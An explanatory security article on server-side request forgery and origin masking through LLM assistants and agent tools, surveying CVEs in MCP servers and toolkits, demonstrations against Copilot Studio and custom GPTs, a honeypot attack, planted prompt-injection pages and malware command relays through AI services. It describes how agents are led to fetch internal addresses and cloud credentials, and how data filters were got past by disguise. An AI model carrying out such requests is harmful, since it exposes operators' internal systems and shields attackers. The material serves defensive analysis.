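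Valkey, a fast data store, is more restrictive, but access still depends on where a connection comes from. Valkey's *Security* describes a protected mode for installations with default settings and no password, in which Valkey answers only programs on its own machine. This blocks connections from the internet but wouldn't block a fetcher on the same machine. However, Valkey uses its own protocol, so an ordinary page fetcher is badly suited to communicating with it.

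These defaults are convenient for an engineer setting up a private network, and they work as long as every program inside acts only for the company. But the assistant also acts on requests from the public. The stock system can identify the assistant's machine as the source of a request, but it can't detect that a customer chose the address.

### Metadata services and stolen credentials

The metadata service on the assistant's own machine may be a more valuable target than the stock page. By convention, its address is the same at most cloud companies, so an attacker doesn't have to guess it. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the service provides the credentials of the machine's role, which is AWS's equivalent of a service account. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service solved an older security problem. Without it, developers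 had to put credentials on each machine themselves, whereas the service provides temporary credentials and replaces them automatically.

In the original version of the service, a program gets these credentials by sending an ordinary GET request to the right address. AWS's manual page *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that the data has no authentication or cryptographic protection and that potentially any software on the machine can read it. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns operators about services that make web requests on their behalf, such as proxies and programs that check web pages for errors. A chatbot's page fetcher carries the same risk.

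AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service in 2019. A program must first send a PUT request, a type websites and browsers seldom use, to get a secret token. It must then include the token in a header, a labelled line of extra information, with each later request. A fetcher that accepts only an address and sends only GET requests can't do either. AWS's analysis of real vulnerabilities found that these two requirements protect against the vast majority of SSRF flaws. That analysis predates today's LLM tools, and the protection is weaker if a tool lets the model choose the request type and headers. The protection also depends on the operator turning off the original version, which AWS left on by default when it introduced the new one.

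If the fetcher returns the credentials and the model repeats them in the chat, the customer can use them from another computer without the assistant. AWS demonstrated this by copying credentials from one machine and using them elsewhere to list the contents of a private storage area. Its monitoring service raised a high-severity alert soon afterwards. The credentials expire, but an attacker can fetch new ones as long as the vulnerability remains.

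The attacker's access now depends on the role's permissions, not on which machines the fetcher can contact. If the role can only read the shop's public policy documents, the attacker gains very little from the theft. If an engineer gave the role access to all the company's storage, the attacker can read customer files that none of the assistant's tools was meant to open.

The best-known example of such a theft, at Capital One in 2019, didn't involve a language model. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the intruder tricked a misconfigured firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. In a later statement to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in Stella's *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach* (2019), AWS said it believed the attacker had used SSRF, and that the permissions Capital One had set were "likely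 broader than intended".

### Fetching, querying and running code

Unlike a page fetcher, a database tool usually connects to the same database every time, so the attacker can influence only the query. If the model writes the whole query, the database account's permissions limit what the attacker can do. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe earlier research on a chatbot whose database account could read every table and run any type of command. A plain request for the contents of the user table was enough to make the model write the matching query.

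A tool that runs code is the most dangerous of the three. Unless the operator isolates it, the code can read files and stored credentials on its machine, use non-web protocols, and open its own connections, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the fetcher.

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws in MCP servers, programs that offer tools to language models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They looked for places where text from a tool call could alter a system command, a web request or a file path. In one server, a tool for saving files inserted the file name, unchecked, into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a customer who could choose the file name could run any command. The researchers don't count tools whose stated purpose is to run commands, because that is their expected behaviour. This rule is sensible for finding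 bugs, but an operator who offers such a tool to the public lets strangers run code even if the tool has no bugs.

### How this differs from ordinary SSRF

In ordinary SSRF, the attacker might type an internal address into a form that previews links. The code fetches exactly that address, and the same input normally produces the same result. In the furniture shop, a language model is between the customer and the fetcher, which has both advantages and disadvantages for the attacker.

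The customer can write in plain language without knowing the tool's name or arguments, because the model fills them in. The model can also chain calls, for example by opening the stock page, finding a link to a supplier list and opening that too. It can pick out the few useful lines from a long page. An attacker using ordinary SSRF could do most of this with a script, so the model mainly saves work. How much it saves is unclear from the TicketOracle experiment, because the attacker supplied the exact address each time, so the model didn't have to find anything.

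The model can also refuse, pick the wrong tool or change the address. Sun and colleagues describe a server with 16 tools, some with overlapping purposes, where the model may choose a harmless tool that resembles the vulnerable one. They also note that a model may rewrite an argument that looks malicious. To overcome these problems, they built a system that repeatedly revised its messages, using feedback from a modified copy of the server that showed how far each attempt had got. The shop's customer would not have this feedback, because they see only the assistant's replies.

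Those replies may also be wrong. The assistant might invent a stock page, as the jailbroken shop chatbot from 2024 invented customer data. An attacker who can't see the original page may struggle to tell whether the reply is real.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it doesn't separate instructions from data. He advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools.

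Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that in SSRF, the model usually passes the attacker's influence on to code that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. So although the shop can't guarantee that the model will never write a tool call for the stock page, it can write a fetcher that won't carry one out.

### Is the assistant a proxy?

*LLM Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, by the security company Invicti, describes such an attack as "effectively turning the AI system into a proxy" for internal and external resources. But few tools do what the word "proxy" suggests, which is to relay whatever the user sends and return the replies unchanged.

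| Tool | What the user can influence | What it can relay |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | An order number | One fixed query |
| Database query tool | The query | Queries to one database |
| Page fetcher | The address | Requests for single pages |
| General web request tool | The address, request type, headers and content | Most web requests, one at a time |
| Code runner with network access | The program | Almost any traffic the network allows |

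Only the code runner can act as a full proxy, holding a connection open and passing data in both directions, though the operator may limit how long a program can run. A general web request tool comes close for web traffic, but the replies still pass through the model unless the application displays them directly. The order lookup isn't really a proxy, because the customer can't change where the request goes.

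The page fetcher is a proxy in MITRE's broad sense when it opens an internal page. The term fits less well when it opens a public website, because the customer could visit the site directly and so MITRE's second condition isn't met. But an attacker might still use the fetcher just to hide the source of malicious requests, which the same MITRE entry lists as a possible consequence.

Browsing the whole stock system one page at a time would be slow, but stealing credentials from the original version of the metadata service could take only one or two requests.

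## Has this been found in real software?

Researchers have reported server-side request forgery (SSRF) in many programs that connect language models to tools, and they have demonstrated it against live services run by Microsoft and OpenAI. Attackers have exploited it too, but in the best-documented case the attacker sent requests straight to a model server and didn't need to manipulate a model with prompts. There is much less evidence for the furniture shop's main worry, that a stranger could reach a company's internal systems through a finished chatbot.

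### Flaws in agent toolkits

Many developers get their web fetcher from a toolkit, a package of ready-made code for building agents, and inherit any flaws in its tools. In 2026 researchers reported flaws of this kind in three toolkits. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The web crawler in PraisonAI (CVE-2026-40150) closely resembles the shop's fetcher. According to *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026), the original advisory as republished in OSV, a database of open-source flaws, the crawler fetched any address the model supplied, without checking it. It could open internal pages and query a cloud machine's metadata service. If a particular networking library was missing, it could also read files from the machine's disk. Some developers may not have known their agents had the crawler, because PraisonAI included it by default in its profile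 for research agents.

The advisory gives two ways to trigger the flaw, neither of which requires a jailbreak. A user can ask the agent to fetch an internal address, or a web page that the agent has already crawled can contain an instruction to fetch one. The advisory's demonstration code calls the crawler directly, without a model, so it proves that the crawler is unsafe but not that a model would pass on the request. In the TicketOracle experiment, some models passed on every such request and others passed on none.

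AgentScope's flaw (CVE-2026-6604) is a blind SSRF. Its tools for varying images and transcribing audio download a file from an address in the model's tool call. Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604*, which credits a GitHub note by the researcher YLChen-007, explains that an attacker can exploit this with an ordinary chat request to vary an "image" at an internal address. AgentScope then forwards whatever it downloaded to OpenAI's image service, which rejects anything that isn't an image. The attacker sees only an error message, but can work out which internal services are running from whether the error is a refused connection, a timeout or a wrong file format. If an internal server holds a real image, OpenAI's service might accept it, and the attacker would learn more than Hermes Codex suggests.

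A flaw in Strands Agents (CVE-2026-15746) could leak a secret key outside the company. One of its tools stores an agent's memories in Elasticsearch, a search database, and it let the model fill in the database's address. If the model gave an address but no key, the tool sent the operator's own key to that address. According to the security company Rapid7, a crafted prompt could therefore direct the key to an attacker's server. Following OpenAI's advice not to have the model supply values that the code already has would have prevented this, since the operator knows its own database's address.

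A stolen key is most useful if the attacker can also reach the database. If the database accepts connections only from inside the private network, the attacker needs another way in, such as an unsafe web fetcher. Rapid7 recommends that every operator replace the key as a precaution, since upgrading the toolkit doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied.

Similar flaws had turned up in 2025. *CVE-2025-5276*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes one in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain text. A crafted prompt could make three of its tools send requests to addresses the attacker chose and return the responses. The entry links to a change in the project's code.

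LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, supports both document retrieval and agents. Users can give agents "actions", which are requests to other services. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-69222*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, explains that the default settings didn't restrict which services these actions could contact, so an agent could reach internal components, including the API that LibreChat uses for document retrieval. The attacker configures the request directly instead of jailbreaking a model into making it, so the model's refusals offer no protection.

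Some flaws in this kind of software don't involve a model. The MCP server mcp-atlassian connects assistants to Jira, a program for tracking work. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that the server accepted connections from other machines without a login, so anyone on the same network could use a developer's computer "as a proxy into the corporate network". Bishop Fox, another security company, describes how Pluto's researchers combined this with a second flaw to run their own code on the computer, using only a direct web request.

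The same was true of the MCP Registry, a directory where assistants can find MCP servers. Its developers had written a filter for private addresses to prevent SSRF, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) explains that the filter missed some less common kinds of address in IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses.

### Demonstrations against Microsoft and OpenAI

In two demonstrations, researchers tested attacks on live services that millions of people could already use. A flaw in a package, by contrast, may never matter if nobody runs the package in a dangerous way.

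The first case was in 2024, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom chatbots. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the company's researchers exploited the tool's ability to make web requests. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Exploit Leaks Sensitive Cloud Data* reports that they reached the metadata service and internal databases in Microsoft's infrastructure. Several customers shared that infrastructure, so the flaw might have affected more than one of them.

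Copilot Studio already had protection against SSRF, but Microsoft said in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* that a logged-in attacker could bypass it. Microsoft announced that August that it had fully mitigated the flaw.

In 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at the company Open Security, found a similar problem in ChatGPT while building a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot for a particular purpose. Builders can give custom GPTs actions, much like LibreChat's, that send requests to an address they choose. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI didn't properly check these addresses and that Krut used the feature to query the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. He obtained an Azure access token, a temporary credential.

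*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) traces the attack to redirects and headers, both of which can weaken SSRF protection. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it.

Neither demonstration matches the furniture shop's situation. Both flaws were in features for building a chatbot, where the builder can set up a web request directly without jailbreaking anything. The systems at risk belonged to the company that hosted the chatbot, so the equivalent attacker would be the shop itself, attacking its supplier. The shop is worried about a customer, who can only type into the finished assistant.

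### A real attack on a decoy

LMDeploy, developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a program for running language models on one's own servers. Some of the models it runs accept images, and a request can include the address of an image for the server to download. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy didn't check whether that address was internal (CVE-2026-33626).

The server fetches the image before the model receives it, so the model has no chance to refuse. The attacker doesn't have to make the model call a tool either, because the image's address is a separate field in the request, and the message text can be ordinary.

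Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) is a first-hand account of someone exploiting this flaw. The security company ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy as a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. The first attack came on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. Nobody had published working attack code, but the advisory named the affected file and described the missing check.

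The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. The first was to the metadata service for cloud credentials, and the second was to the local port that Redis, a data store, normally uses. The attacker then gave the server the address of a public service that logs incoming connections, which would reveal whether the server could contact the outside internet. Next, they read the server's list of available commands and tried one that can disconnect machines working together on a model. Finally, they tried three more local ports, including the usual one for the MySQL database.

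This is good evidence that attackers know what to look for behind an AI server, but weaker evidence of harm, since the target was a decoy and Sysdig doesn't report any real victims. The 12-hour figure would be about three and a half days if counted from 18 April, when LMDeploy's developers published the advisory in their own repository. Sysdig doesn't count from that date because there is no easy way to search such advisories without watching each repository.

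Sysdig also notes that the attacker switched between two models, and suggests the attacker knew that some models refuse suspicious inputs. That explanation is doubtful, because a refusal would come too late to stop the download. The one request Sysdig explicitly links to the second model didn't contain an image address.

Earlier, in March 2025, SecurityWeek reported that attackers were exploiting a year-old flaw in a third-party ChatGPT tool to target financial companies and US government organisations. The report shows that attackers go after software built around chatbots, but it doesn't show that they get in by chatting.

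### Instructions planted in web pages

Attackers write prompts for other people's agents. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*. The team searched its records of web traffic for pages containing hidden or misleading instructions to AI systems, and identified 22 techniques for writing and concealing them.

One page advertising military glasses with a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, most of them invisible to a human reader. Other pages contained instructions for agents to delete their database, buy a subscription or run a command that would overload the machine.

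Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Its evidence supports this for attempted attacks, but the team had little information about which attempts worked, so it rated each one by what the attacker seemed to want. It knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a deployed ad checker. Its list of attackers' aims includes stealing sensitive information and destroying data, but not using an agent to reach an internal network.

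Google has looked for planted instructions on a larger scale, in a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors can embed instructions, as well as outside attackers. Some of Unit 42's examples are jokes or attempts to keep bots from copying a site.

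The number of planted pages makes little difference to a hostile user of the shop's assistant, who can simply type instructions into the chat.

### What each attack required

In the published descriptions, none of the named cases requires a jailbreak, although a cautious model might refuse some of the prompts.

| Software | Evidence | What the attacker supplies | What was within reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
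| PraisonAI | Flaw report | A prompt or a planted page | Internal pages, cloud credentials, sometimes local files | Version 1.5.128 |
| AgentScope | Flaw report | A prompt | Which internal services are running | Unclear; Hermes Codex advises a version after 1.0.18, if available |
| Strands Agents | Flaw report | A prompt and a server to receive the key | The operator's database key | Version 0.7.0 |
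| LibreChat | Flaw report | An agent with a chosen action | Internal components, including document retrieval | Version 0.8.1-rc2 |
| mcp-atlassian | Flaw report with a working attack | A direct web request | The corporate network and files on the machine | Version 0.17.0 |
| MCP Registry | Flaw report | A direct web request | Some private network addresses | Version 1.7.7 |
| Copilot Studio | Live demonstration | A web request set up by a logged-in user | Metadata service and internal databases | Microsoft mitigated it in 2024 |
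| Custom GPTs | Live demonstration | An action set up by the builder | An Azure access token | OpenAI patched it in 2025 |
| LMDeploy | Attack on a decoy | A direct web request | Metadata service and local ports | Version 0.12.3 |

Because attackers could exploit these flaws with direct requests, a filter for malicious prompts would not have protected mcp-atlassian or the MCP Registry, and a better-trained model would not have protected LMDeploy.

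### How common are these flaws?

*VIPER-MCP*, the May 2026 study of MCP servers, is the most careful attempt at a count. Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public GitHub repositories and kept 39,884 after removing those that weren't servers or were written in other programming languages. Their system examined each of these in two phases.

1. It analysed the code without running it, tracing text from a tool's arguments to dangerous functions, and identified which tool an attacker would have to call.
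2. It started the server, connected it to an agent and had a language model write messages that might trigger the flaw. It scored the results and revised the messages over several rounds.

The system confirmed a flaw only if the agent called the right tool, the attacker's text reached the dangerous function, and this had an observable effect. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 376 repositories. By the time of the paper, 67 had CVE numbers.

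Only a minority of these flaws are SSRF. Of the 66 rows in the paper's list of flaws with CVE numbers, nine involve web requests, 23 involve only file access, and 34 involve running commands, which is the most dangerous kind for the furniture shop.

The total of 106 is probably too low. The system covered only three types of flaw, and it couldn't test servers that depended on unavailable outside services. To check how much it missed, Sun and colleagues ran it on 130 servers with known flaws, and it failed on ten (7.7%). However, 67 of those servers were included because the system had already found their flaws. If it found them all again, the ten failures were among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of about 16%.

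The study also offers some evidence on whether a cautious model would help, because the researchers tried five models as the agent that received the attack messages. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the messages, the system triggered flaws on 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model was the agent. In the TicketOracle experiment, by contrast, the choice of model made a very large difference.

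The attack messages may explain this. The TicketOracle researchers didn't try to optimise theirs, while *VIPER-MCP* disguised its requests as routine work and kept rewriting them, using feedback that the shop's customer wouldn't have. In one case, the agent kept correcting a malicious file path until *VIPER-MCP* presented it as text that must not be changed, and the attack succeeded in the eighth round. That request came close to a jailbreak, though the agent seems to have been correcting the input more than refusing it.

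### False alarms

Automated searches without this kind of confirmation report many more flaws. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used a language model to look for flaws in about 19,000 MCP repositories. It reported 17,558, then reviewed its own findings and kept just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which kept 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed 93, about 4% of the 2,287 sampled.

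The three most common types of confirmed flaw, which did not include SSRF, let an attacker alter database queries, run code or open files outside the intended folder.

From this, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories contain an exploitable flaw, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They get there by applying the 4% to 19,000 repositories. But the 4% is a share of reported flaws, not of repositories, so it should apply to the 15,000 reports:

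(93 ÷ 2,287) × 15,000 ≈ 610 flaws

Some repositories have more than one flaw, so the number of affected repositories would be lower still. Adjusting for real flaws that the second model wrongly discarded, as the researchers do, could raise the estimate to about 1,000. Either way, a large majority of the original reports were false alarms or flaws that didn't matter.

### The 36.7% figure

The widely repeated claim that 36.7% of MCP servers have SSRF flaws is much more alarming. It comes from BlueRock, a security company that examined more than 7,000 MCP servers. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a blog post from May, reports BlueRock's finding as 36.7% "potentially vulnerable", but the next sentence gives the figure as "over 2,500 vulnerable servers", and the headline also omits "potentially". The security company CloudSEK likewise writes that BlueRock found 36.7% vulnerable, and Bishop Fox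 has a heading about SSRF "Across 2,500 MCP Servers".

Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* says the servers share "unbounded network fetch behavior", meaning they will fetch from any address. Neither Petri nor the blog post mentions a test that confirmed an attack on each server, so the figure is best read as the share of servers with a feature that could be dangerous. It isn't comparable with the 106 flaws that *VIPER-MCP* confirmed by attacking the servers.

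BlueRock did demonstrate an attack on one of them, Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents and web pages into plain text for language models. On an Amazon cloud machine with the original version of the metadata service, the researchers could use MarkItDown to get the machine's credentials. Microsoft didn't accept that this was a significant risk. In a statement Petri quotes, it argued that a user would have to use the feature "in a way that is outside its intended design". According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft also rejected another company's report about MarkItDown, saying the tool was working as intended.

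Whether Microsoft is right depends on who uses the converter. On an employee's own laptop, it fetches pages for someone who could open most of them anyway, and an attacker would first have to mislead that person's assistant. If the furniture shop put it behind its public chat window, the converter would become a confused deputy, fetching internal pages for strangers. The code is identical in both cases, so scanning it can't show which one is dangerous.

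### From flawed packages to deployed applications

A flawed package puts a company at risk only if the company runs an affected version with the affected tool switched on, and a stranger can send messages to the model or requests to the server itself. The company's network must also let the tool contact a valuable system, and that system must answer without a further check. None of the counts above measures how often all these conditions are met.

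Oliveira and Fiser manually reviewed 438 reported flaws and put 56% of them in a category for reports that ignored the surrounding context. In some cases, for example, the second model had flagged a way to write to a database when the tool already allowed users to do that. In others, an attacker would already have needed access to the machine. The researchers caution that some of these flaws could still be exploitable in the right circumstances.

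Counting packages also gives a hobby project with no users the same weight as a popular one. Among the examples Sun and colleagues describe, the server with an SSRF flaw had 246 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, while the most popular server had about 11,000. But stars don't measure installations, and a company can run a program for thousands of customers without anyone starring it. An attacker tried to exploit LMDeploy within days, even though it had fewer than 8,000 stars, far fewer than the best-known programs of its kind.

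A count can also understate the problem, because companies write private tools that no search of GitHub will find, and developers copy code from well-known examples. Petri reports this concern about Anthropic's Git MCP server, which other developers use as a model. Researchers at the security company Cyata found three flaws in it. Anthropic fixed them in December 2025, but the fix doesn't reach servers whose developers had already copied the old code.

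Internet scans come closer to measuring real deployments. CloudSEK cites one by the company Knostic, which found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone could contact. Knostic checked 119 by hand, and all of them revealed their list of internal tools without requiring a login. That is a serious lapse, but it doesn't prove that a stranger could use those tools to reach anything else.

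## Can an attacker hide behind the application's network address?

A hostile customer can also point the furniture shop's fetcher at someone else's public website. The website's log will then show the shop's address instead of the customer's. This origin masking hides the customer from the website, but usually not from the shop, which can log the chat, or from the model provider, which can log the text the model processed.

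### What the outside website sees

A website needs a return address to send a page, and it normally logs that address along with the time, the page and the visiting program's self-reported name. The shop's fetcher opens its own connection from the shop's cloud machine, so the website receives nothing about the customer's connection unless the shop's engineers chose to pass it on. If the model provider runs the fetching tool, the connection comes from an address the provider uses instead of the shop's.

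An attacker could use this to send single requests that appear to come from the application, pass commands to malware, multiply traffic against a target, or exploit a target's trust in the application. The evidence for these uses varies widely.

### Relaying a request

A customer can use the assistant to look for weak points in a stranger's website, or to keep reading a site that has blocked them. They give the assistant one address after another, and the site's log records visits from a furniture retailer. This doesn't require a jailbreak, because the fetcher is meant to open web pages. In the experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, several models forwarded nearly every request even though the addresses were internal, and a model has less reason to refuse an ordinary public page.

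The customer gets a poor proxy, though. A fetcher that only reads pages can't submit a login form, so it is little use for guessing passwords. If it caches recently opened pages, a repeated request may never reach the target. It may also refuse addresses outside an approved list. The customer has to send a chat message and wait some seconds for every page, so an attacker who needs thousands of requests would do better with an ordinary proxy service.

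### Relaying commands to malware

Malware on an infected computer needs a command-and-control channel to receive instructions and send back what it finds. A direct connection to an unknown server may attract attention. If the malware instead uses a popular AI assistant to fetch the attacker's web page, the company's security staff see only a connection to a service their colleagues also use. In this case the application hides the traffic's destination from the owner of the infected computer.

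*RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) is an early demonstration. A test program repeatedly asked ChatGPT to visit a page the researchers controlled. A plugin, which gave ChatGPT access to outside services, fetched the page, and ChatGPT's reply contained the next command. The program sent results back by the same route.

The researchers used a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to write the malicious code that the program then ran. They did not use one for the relay, which consisted of requests to read a web page. ChatGPT had no obvious reason to refuse those requests.

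The relay was also slow and fragile. OpenAI limited how many messages a user could send to GPT-4, and the program had used six before it received its first command. After that, each check for commands and each result used another message. CAPTCHAs often interrupted the program, and the service the researchers relied on to solve them became less and less reliable. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's own browsing feature in July 2023, and some plugins disappeared or stopped connecting during the work, so the researchers had to find replacements.

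Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes a similar relay with far fewer requirements. It ran through xAI's Grok and Microsoft Copilot without an account, a paid key or a jailbreak. The researchers set up a website about Siamese cats with a command on one page. Their test program asked each assistant to summarise the page, then read the command in the answer and opened the computer's calculator. Some services tried to block data that looked obviously sensitive, but the researchers got past this by disguising it.

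Beckerich and colleagues had recommended that fetchers refuse bare numerical addresses, require a valid certificate for encrypted connections and reject recently registered domain names. Check Point's researchers encountered restrictions much like the first two and satisfied them by registering a domain and setting up an encrypted site. They don't mention a check on the domain's age. These rules make an attacker leave a few more traces, such as a domain registration, but they don't stop the relay.

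Check Point says in a companion article, *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels*, that it had not seen attackers use the method in active campaigns. Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches pages. Check Point also informed xAI but doesn't report a fix for Grok.

Attackers had already used an AI company's servers to relay commands and results in a real intrusion, although no model took part. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that the company's investigators found in July 2025, after the intruders had spent several months in the victim's network. The goal appeared to be long-term espionage. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom assistants, to collect them and return encrypted results after running them. For each infected computer, the malware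 also created a vector store, the kind of document index that a retrieval application searches, and named it after the computer.

SesameOp needed no jailbreak because it never requested anything from a model. The attackers used the interface's normal features, so OpenAI had no flaw to patch. Instead, OpenAI disabled the key and the account it believed they had used. The key was written into the malware, so disabling it would have cut off any copy that relied on it. Check Point's relay can't be cut off this way because it uses a service that is open to anonymous users, so there is no key to cancel and perhaps no account to close.

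Other malware uses AI services without relaying anything through them. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) covers CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini for its next action. Their responses replace some of the attacker's decisions. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) reports that the public sample contains dummy credentials and that Cisco's security team, Talos, has not confirmed that anyone has deployed the malware.

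A company can block all of these methods by blocking the AI service. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness in an earlier piece of malware that fetched its code from OpenAI. But a company whose staff use Copilot all day won't want to block it. Microsoft gives its customers a search that lists which programs on each computer contact OpenAI, so an unfamiliar one stands out.

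The furniture shop's assistant could in principle relay commands too, if its fetcher opens any website. It would be a strange choice, though, because an office computer that contacts a furniture shop all night is likely to look odd, while thousands of office computers contact a major AI assistant every few minutes.

### The CERT warning about jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes reports of software flaws, has linked jailbreaks to this kind of hiding. Its report *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks, one that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven of them. The report warns that legitimate services such as these "can function as a proxy", hiding an attacker's malicious activity.

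The warning is a single sentence with no example. The jailbreaks it refers to make a model write forbidden content, such as phishing emails, and the centre considers them low in severity on their own. The warning's general point about hiding is sound, as SesameOp had shown by the end of that year. But the command relays worked without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak-proof model would not prevent masking.

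The centre also says that affected companies changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It publishes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which promises continued improvement but doesn't describe a specific change.

### Multiplying traffic

In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch disclosed a way to make OpenAI's servers carry out a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which overwhelms a website with requests from many machines. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Crawler Reflective DDOS Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces his advisory. Part of ChatGPT's web service accepted a list of links, and OpenAI's crawler, its automatic page fetcher, opened every link on the list. OpenAI didn't limit the length of the list or check whether the links all led to the same site.

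The attacker needed no special privileges or jailbreak. The flaw was in ordinary code, and the advisory doesn't mention a language model at any step of the attack.

Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks?* (2025), drawing on a report in The Register, says that one request could become as many as 5,000 requests a second to the target. The demonstration code in Flesch's advisory sends only 50 requests, and Flesch doesn't report a test against a real site. The attacker also had to supply every link, and 5,000 links of 50 characters each come to about 250 kilobytes, so the original request would have been fairly large. The target, however, would have had to handle thousands of separate connections.

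Flesch's sample log shows that a victim would have seen visits from several Microsoft Azure addresses in the same second, all under the name ChatGPT-User and with a link to OpenAI's page about its bots. A victim could have identified OpenAI immediately, but getting it to act was harder. Flesch wrote that he tried OpenAI's security, privacy and support contacts, and several at Microsoft, and got either no answer or automated replies. He also tried to reach the network company Cloudflare through HackerOne, which handles reports of flaws, but HackerOne's staff closed his report and refused to forward it. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that OpenAI later disabled the vulnerable part of the service and that the demonstration stopped working. By Flesch's account, the companies ignored or dismissed his reports until the press covered the flaw.

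The furniture shop's assistant multiplies traffic much less. If it used its fetcher as often as *AgenticRAG* called its search tools, one message would produce about five page visits. The number could rise if the shop gave it a crawler that follows every link on a page, or if its code accepted long lists of addresses.

### Address ranges and signed requests

A website can try to identify which service sent an unfamiliar visitor in its log. The name a visitor gives is weak evidence, because any program can use the name ChatGPT-User, so AI companies publish the addresses their services use. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* gives one list for ChatGPT's integrations, including custom GPT actions, and another for its cloud coding agent. OpenAI warns that a match identifies its network, "not a specific user or workspace". All custom GPTs share the first list, so a target can't tell from the address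 which one contacted it.

The lists can also be out of date. On OpenAI's developer forum, msandersfresha, in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported connections from seven addresses that were missing from a list last updated on 24 June 2026. So a match with the list is good evidence that a request came from OpenAI's network, but a request from an unlisted address may have come from there too.

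A cryptographic signature is better evidence of who sent a request than a name or an address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes such signatures for a browser that ChatGPT operates on a user's behalf. OpenAI signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on chatgpt.com. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, downloads the public key and checks the signature. A program that only copies ChatGPT's name can't produce a valid signature.

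Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The request listed the browser as ordinary Chrome and carried a signature in separate headers. The signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the page and the address of chatgpt.com, and it expired after an hour. None of those fields depends on who asked for the page. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control it.

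A signature therefore proves which service sent a request but doesn't identify the person behind it. OpenAI could add a code for each user, but if the code were the same on every site, websites could use it to track people across the web.

### Borrowing the application's good name

Identification can even help a hostile user, because many websites treat a recognised AI service better than an unknown visitor. OpenAI tells site owners how to let its browser through the bot filters of Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN. Sites hosted on Vercel need no extra configuration to allow it. Someone whose own script would fail a bot check might get in by asking ChatGPT to visit instead.

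OpenAI has limited what such a visitor can do. At launch, its Cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments. This use is plausible but much less well documented than command relays, because neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare describes an attacker exploiting the browser's status.

The attack is more worrying when the application has its own account at the target. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant can book deliveries through a courier company, which recognises the shop by a secret key. If a customer gets the assistant to cancel other people's deliveries, the courier receives properly authorised instructions from a regular client. This is the confused deputy problem again, but with a victim outside the shop's network. A signature or an address check would make this worse if the courier took it as proof that the shop had approved the request.

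OpenAI tells companies that connect services to ChatGPT not to use an address list in place of a login. If an app needs to know who the user is, OpenAI recommends that the user separately log in and grant permission. The courier could ask for the same before it cancels a delivery, so that it has a record of the customer as well as the shop.

### Tracing a request back to the customer

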